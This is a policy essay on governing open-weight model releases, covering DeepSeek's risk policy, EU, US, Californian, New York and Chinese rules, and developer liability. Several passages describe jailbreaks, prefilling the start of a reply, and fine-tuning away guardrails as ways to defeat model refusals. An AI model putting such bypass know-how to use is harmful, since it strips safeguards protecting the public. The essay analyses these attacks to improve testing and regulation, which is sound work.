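It's good that a named group has to approve a release, because that makes somebody responsible for it. But several of its members work on developing and selling the models. If each part of the company had one member in the group and a simple majority decided, the other six could outvote the safety team's representative. DeepSeek could reduce this problem by giving that person a veto over publishing weights, or by requiring the group to record and publish any objections.

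An internal committee can also change the rules. DeepSeek plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. Regular reviews are necessary because the field moves fast, but the company could use one to loosen a rule that was about to block a release.

Outsiders have little influence over this process. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that nobody can verify whether a company follows its own safety framework. It cites Meta, which published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework.

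Özcan and colleagues make a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. They say it relied on a changing standard and on internal frameworks, and lacked external oversight. The criticism about oversight is a little harsh, because METR and others reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. But none of the reviewers could have stopped the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

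DeepSeek has since become more open to outside scrutiny. 程 reports that it commissioned an independent assessment of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November 2026. The finished version of the model had come out more than three months earlier, so the assessment couldn't have affected the decision to release it. Fangcun AI is more independent because it received no money or special access from DeepSeek, but it tested V4.1 Flash through the public API, where DeepSeek controls the service around the model.

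DeepSeek also promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. Each card is to confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and explain the release decision. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, readers will learn far more than they did about V3.2, but the record of the safety margin is internal.

Once the weights are public, outsiders can check whether the developer described the model's refusals accurately, but by then it is too late to affect the release decision. Outside testers who received the weights a month before release could run the same check in time.

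Developers can also overrate a precaution because it sounds effective. DeepSeek's precautions for open weights include licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm. Such terms may deter a company that fears being sued, but they are unlikely to stop a criminal. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade this.

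### Commercial pressure in both directions

刘 doubts that companies will stick to rules they set for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in publishing its models' weights. Inc. Russia describes the availability of DeepSeek's models as one of the company's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and that DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* notes that the policy makes that promise conditional. DeepSeek gave up a popular commitment that it could have kept, which is some evidence that it intends to follow the policy. But it hasn't yet withheld a model under the policy, and the first model that it badly wants to publish will be a much better test.

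Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep weights private. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, other cloud companies could offer the model without DeepSeek's involvement. If DeepSeek withheld its best model and sold access to it, business customers would depend more on DeepSeek's own service, as Inc. Russia points out. Customers who have to keep their data on their own computers would need another supplier, such as Alibaba or Moonshot.

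So a company might publish a risky model to win users, or exaggerate a model's risk to remain its only seller. An undefined safety margin allows both. The invented developer would choose between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 itself, and the difference could be worth millions.

Clear limits set beforehand would help against both temptations. They would help more if competitors adopted the same limits, because a developer that withheld its model would then be less likely to lose customers to a company with looser rules. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard of this kind.

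### Whether the rules cover prefilling

Tse and colleagues come closest to naming attacks on the interface. They describe ordinary users as people who don't change a model's weights but rely on published jailbreaks (known ways of getting past a model's refusals) and other ready-made tools. This description covers prefilling, though they don't mention it. *Beyond the Binary* also discusses jailbreaking in general, and Thinking Machines Lab asks only what happens once the guardrails are gone.

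In their coverage of DeepSeek, 程, 刘 and Exame all describe tests without service filters, and none mentions prefilling. Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* cites Bloomberg's remark that open-weight models attract attackers, who can run them locally and adjust their settings. Prefilling is that kind of control, but Bloomberg was explaining the danger, not describing a condition in DeepSeek's policy.

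A rule doesn't have to name prefilling if it assumes that refusals fail. The worst-case score in Tse and colleagues' framework already includes anything that prefilling could reveal, if the testers do their work well. A list of named attacks might even be harmful, because a developer could test everything on the list and ignore a new attack that appeared a month later.

The omission matters more under a rule that has testers remove the filters but leave the refusals in place. If DeepSeek's testers ask plainly, they could put the invented model in L1. Adding one sentence that requires testers to also control the opening of the reply would put it in L2 or higher.

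DeepSeek also has a reason to test prefilling for its hosted service. It offers the feature in beta for V4 Pro, as HK01's *中美AI競賽｜DeepSeek V4 Pro正式上線 向領先層級邁進* reported in August 2026. Since the policy's test is whether the protections in each channel are sufficient, the company should check whether its filters catch harmful replies that begin with text the customer wrote. If they don't, DeepSeek can repair the filters or switch the feature off the same day.

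## What laws and official standards require

All four of those rules leave the decision to publish with the developer. Governments can limit that freedom, and several have started to. The useful questions about each law or official standard are whether it covers developers of open-weight models, whether they must test for attacks they know about, and whether they must disclose the results or act on them.

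| Law or standard | Covers open-weight developers? | Must they test for known attacks? | Must they disclose or act on the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | yes, but the safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk" | yes, for those models | report to the regulator and, under the Code, release only if the risk is acceptable |
| American federal testing arrangement | unclear, because the criteria are secret | the government does the testing | no public disclosure |
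| California's SB 53 | yes, above a very high computing threshold | no particular test | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | only the largest developers | no particular test | publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | yes | advice only | advice only |

### Europe's exemption and where it ends

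The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including by offering the weights for download, even if the company has no office there.

Developers normally have to keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

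The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, repeats that this exemption applies "unless the model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk means, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

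It can also miss models that people worry about. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip managed about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, which is typical for an H100, the total was

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24,

or about 30% of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Unless it did so for gpt-oss, OpenAI's worst-case study probably went beyond what European law required.

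For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This applies even if developers publish the weights, but the article doesn't list which attacks they must try.

### What the Code expects of a developer that knows

The Code's safety chapter lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and the way a developer releases its model among the possible sources of systemic risk. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given the release strategy. The Code doesn't name prefilling, but this requirement seems to cover it because prefilling is a form of jailbreaking.

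When developers test what a model can do, they have to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are considering. A developer who tested an open-weight model only with plain requests would fall short of this standard.

The more a developer's release decision relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it has to test them. A developer that argues its model is acceptable because it refuses dangerous requests has to make a serious attempt to break those refusals, while one that assumes the refusals will fail has much less to prove about them. This approach is sensible, and it gives developers no credit for refusals they haven't tested.

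Signatories to the Code may release a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model and for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Like DeepSeek's policy, the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If the risks aren't acceptable, signatories must reduce them and assess the model again. The Code suggests holding back the weights at first as one precaution.

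The developer also has to send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The report compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The invented developer from the previous section would have to report the 78 as well as its plain score of 45. The public may learn much less, since signatories have to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

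The Code sets stricter conditions for comparisons with other models than DeepSeek's lowest tier does. A developer can do less testing if its model is about as safe as a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, and the developer must know enough about it. A more capable open-weight model therefore doesn't automatically qualify. These conditions make it harder for risk to increase through a series of small steps, although the older models don't need the full assessment.

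Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Meta declined to. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show the Commission in another way that it complies. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

### Enforcement after the weights are out

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

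A recall order could make the developer take down its own download page, but it wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission's strongest power after open weights are released is therefore the fine, which may deter the next developer.

The duty to assess risk continues after release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes the Commission's guidelines, which require assessment throughout a model's "entire lifecycle" and more thorough assessment before key decisions. Publishing the weights is surely one such decision. If someone discovers a new attack a month after release, the developer may have to update its report to the AI Office.

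Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Tse and colleagues explain. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does this and publishes the result would probably stay below the threshold. Other laws may still apply to them, but most of the responsibility under the AI Act remains with the original developer.

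### American federal policy

The American government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president, to study the question. Its July report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

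The report didn't require developers to do anything. Zhang cites it as one of two official acknowledgements that restricting the most capable open-weight models would be among the strongest safeguards, and notes that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to restrict them. Biden's order is no longer in force, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models.

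In June 2026, President Trump issued an order on AI and security. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The White House then said it would keep the process secret. De Mooy, a policy consultant, argues that the process had no legal basis and relied only on government pressure and companies' reluctance to resist.

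A check before release would suit open weights well. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether its model needs a check or what would count as failing. De Mooy points out that the government published the technical thresholds for encryption export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. The government could do the same for AI.

De Mooy also reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. Such an order couldn't have shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

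Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. According to De Mooy, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require more transparency, independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people copy and modify it, so publishing weights counts. But the law covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would therefore need adversarial testing in Europe but fall outside the Californian law.

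The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law lets them choose the tests. One clause that METR quotes requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" using recognised standards and best practices.

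Zhang concludes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about these risks and haven't prescribed technical measures. That describes California fairly but understates the EU's rules, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing.

A developer's knowledge of prefilling could still matter in California, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company covered by the law knew that prefilling got past its model's refusals nine times out of ten, but wrote that those refusals kept the risk of a biological attack low, it would have trouble arguing that it made the statement in good faith. It wouldn't have this problem if it said nothing about refusals and rated the model as though it never refused requests.

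SB 53 also limits one argument about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models, such as in a library book. A developer can't use this exception by showing that another model, such as Kimi K3, already provides the information.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a known weakness could have been a reason to block a release. The final version is much closer to California's law and focuses on publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents.

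Illinois has its own law on advanced AI, SB 315. A company can't publish weights in one state and keep them out of another, so a developer subject to all three laws has to satisfy the strictest on each point.

### China's third framework

In September 2026, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the third version of its AI guidance. It prepared the document under the direction of the country's internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

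TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) recognises that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. These are two of the main factual claims in the case for acting before publication. The same paragraph criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect their safety rules and users cannot adjust them.

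Its advice is milder than this diagnosis might suggest. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, developers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. None of these measures settles whether a developer should publish the weights.

The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Sheehan and Singer thought in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that the previous version might be an early sign of future technical standards and possibly regulations. Companies therefore have some reason to follow the advice before they have to.

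China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they affect a company's chatbot more directly than its published weights. A 2024 TC260 document sets a test for such services, in which the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A model could pass this test and still comply with nearly every prefilled request.

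More binding rules may follow. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a system based on developer duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

### Liability for a weakness the developer knew about

Even if a developer obeys all these rules, someone harmed by an attacker who used its model could still sue. Some of the relevant law is settled, but how it applies to open weights mostly isn't. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible when people modify a model for harmful purposes.

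Under settled American law, people can be liable for harm if they fail to take reasonable care against a danger they knew or should have known about. A documented weakness helps a victim show that the danger was foreseeable, but the victim also has to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for carelessness in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if

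*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is what the precaution would have cost, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is how large the harm would be. Courts treat this as a guide and rarely put numbers in it. If a precaution only reduces the risk, *P* should be the size of the reduction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model to resist prefilling costs $50,000 and that a successful attack would do $100 million of damage. If the training lowers the chance of an attack from 0.30% to 0.20%, it prevents $100,000 of expected damage, and skipping it looks careless. If convenient copies with the safeguards stripped out will appear within days, the training might lower the chance only to 0.29%, preventing $10,000 of expected damage, and skipping it looks reasonable. The developer knew about the weakness in both cases, so knowing about it isn't enough to make skipping the training careless.

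The developer could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with another model, which is the legal form of the marginal risk argument. Or it could blame the attacker, since a stranger's crime often relieves other people of liability. That defense is not reliable when the crime is the danger they should have guarded against. How a court would apply these principles to downloaded weights is a matter of legal opinion.

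A licence that disclaims all liability may protect the developer against claims from people who accepted it, but a victim who never downloaded the model has not agreed to the licence's terms.

Under new EU product liability rules, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The rules count software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would almost certainly fail for prefilling, since FAR.AI published its study of 50 models in February 2026.

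The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it is unclear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. It is also unclear whether a court would call vulnerability to prefilling a defect when every open-weight model that FAR.AI tested had it. A developer could argue that people can't expect better, and a victim could answer that a weakness may be common because the whole industry is careless.

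### Whether liability discourages testing

A company that tests its model creates records that a victim's lawyers may obtain. An e-mail sent a week before the release, showing that prefilling worked 92% of the time, would be very damaging in court. In America it could also support punitive damages, which courts can award against defendants who consciously disregarded a serious danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to test.

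This would be bad advice for prefilling. The weakness is public, so a developer that never tested for it would still have to explain why it didn't know, and would have no evidence that it took the danger seriously.

The advice is more tempting for a weakness that nobody has found yet. A developer that doesn't look may not know about the weakness, and a victim may struggle to prove that the developer should have known. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid testing when a test would reveal the most.

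Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by making tests compulsory, as Article 55 does for models with systemic risk. Outside testing also helps, because developers can't stop independent evaluators from recording what they find. Under the Code, signatories have to give these evaluators access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an approved reference model. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

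American courts generally don't let a victim use a later repair as proof that a company had been careless, since companies might otherwise leave dangerous products as they are. This rule would probably protect a developer that publishes a corrected model, but it wouldn't cover the developer's earlier test results. Lawmakers could consider similar protection for companies that test before release and publish what they find. Such protection would make it harder for some victims to win, so it would be worth offering only for tests that outsiders can check.

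Publishing the results can already help a developer in disputes with businesses. If a company read that prefilling defeats the model's refusals and still offered the feature to its customers, its case against the developer would be weaker. But the warning wouldn't have helped a person defrauded by one of those customers.
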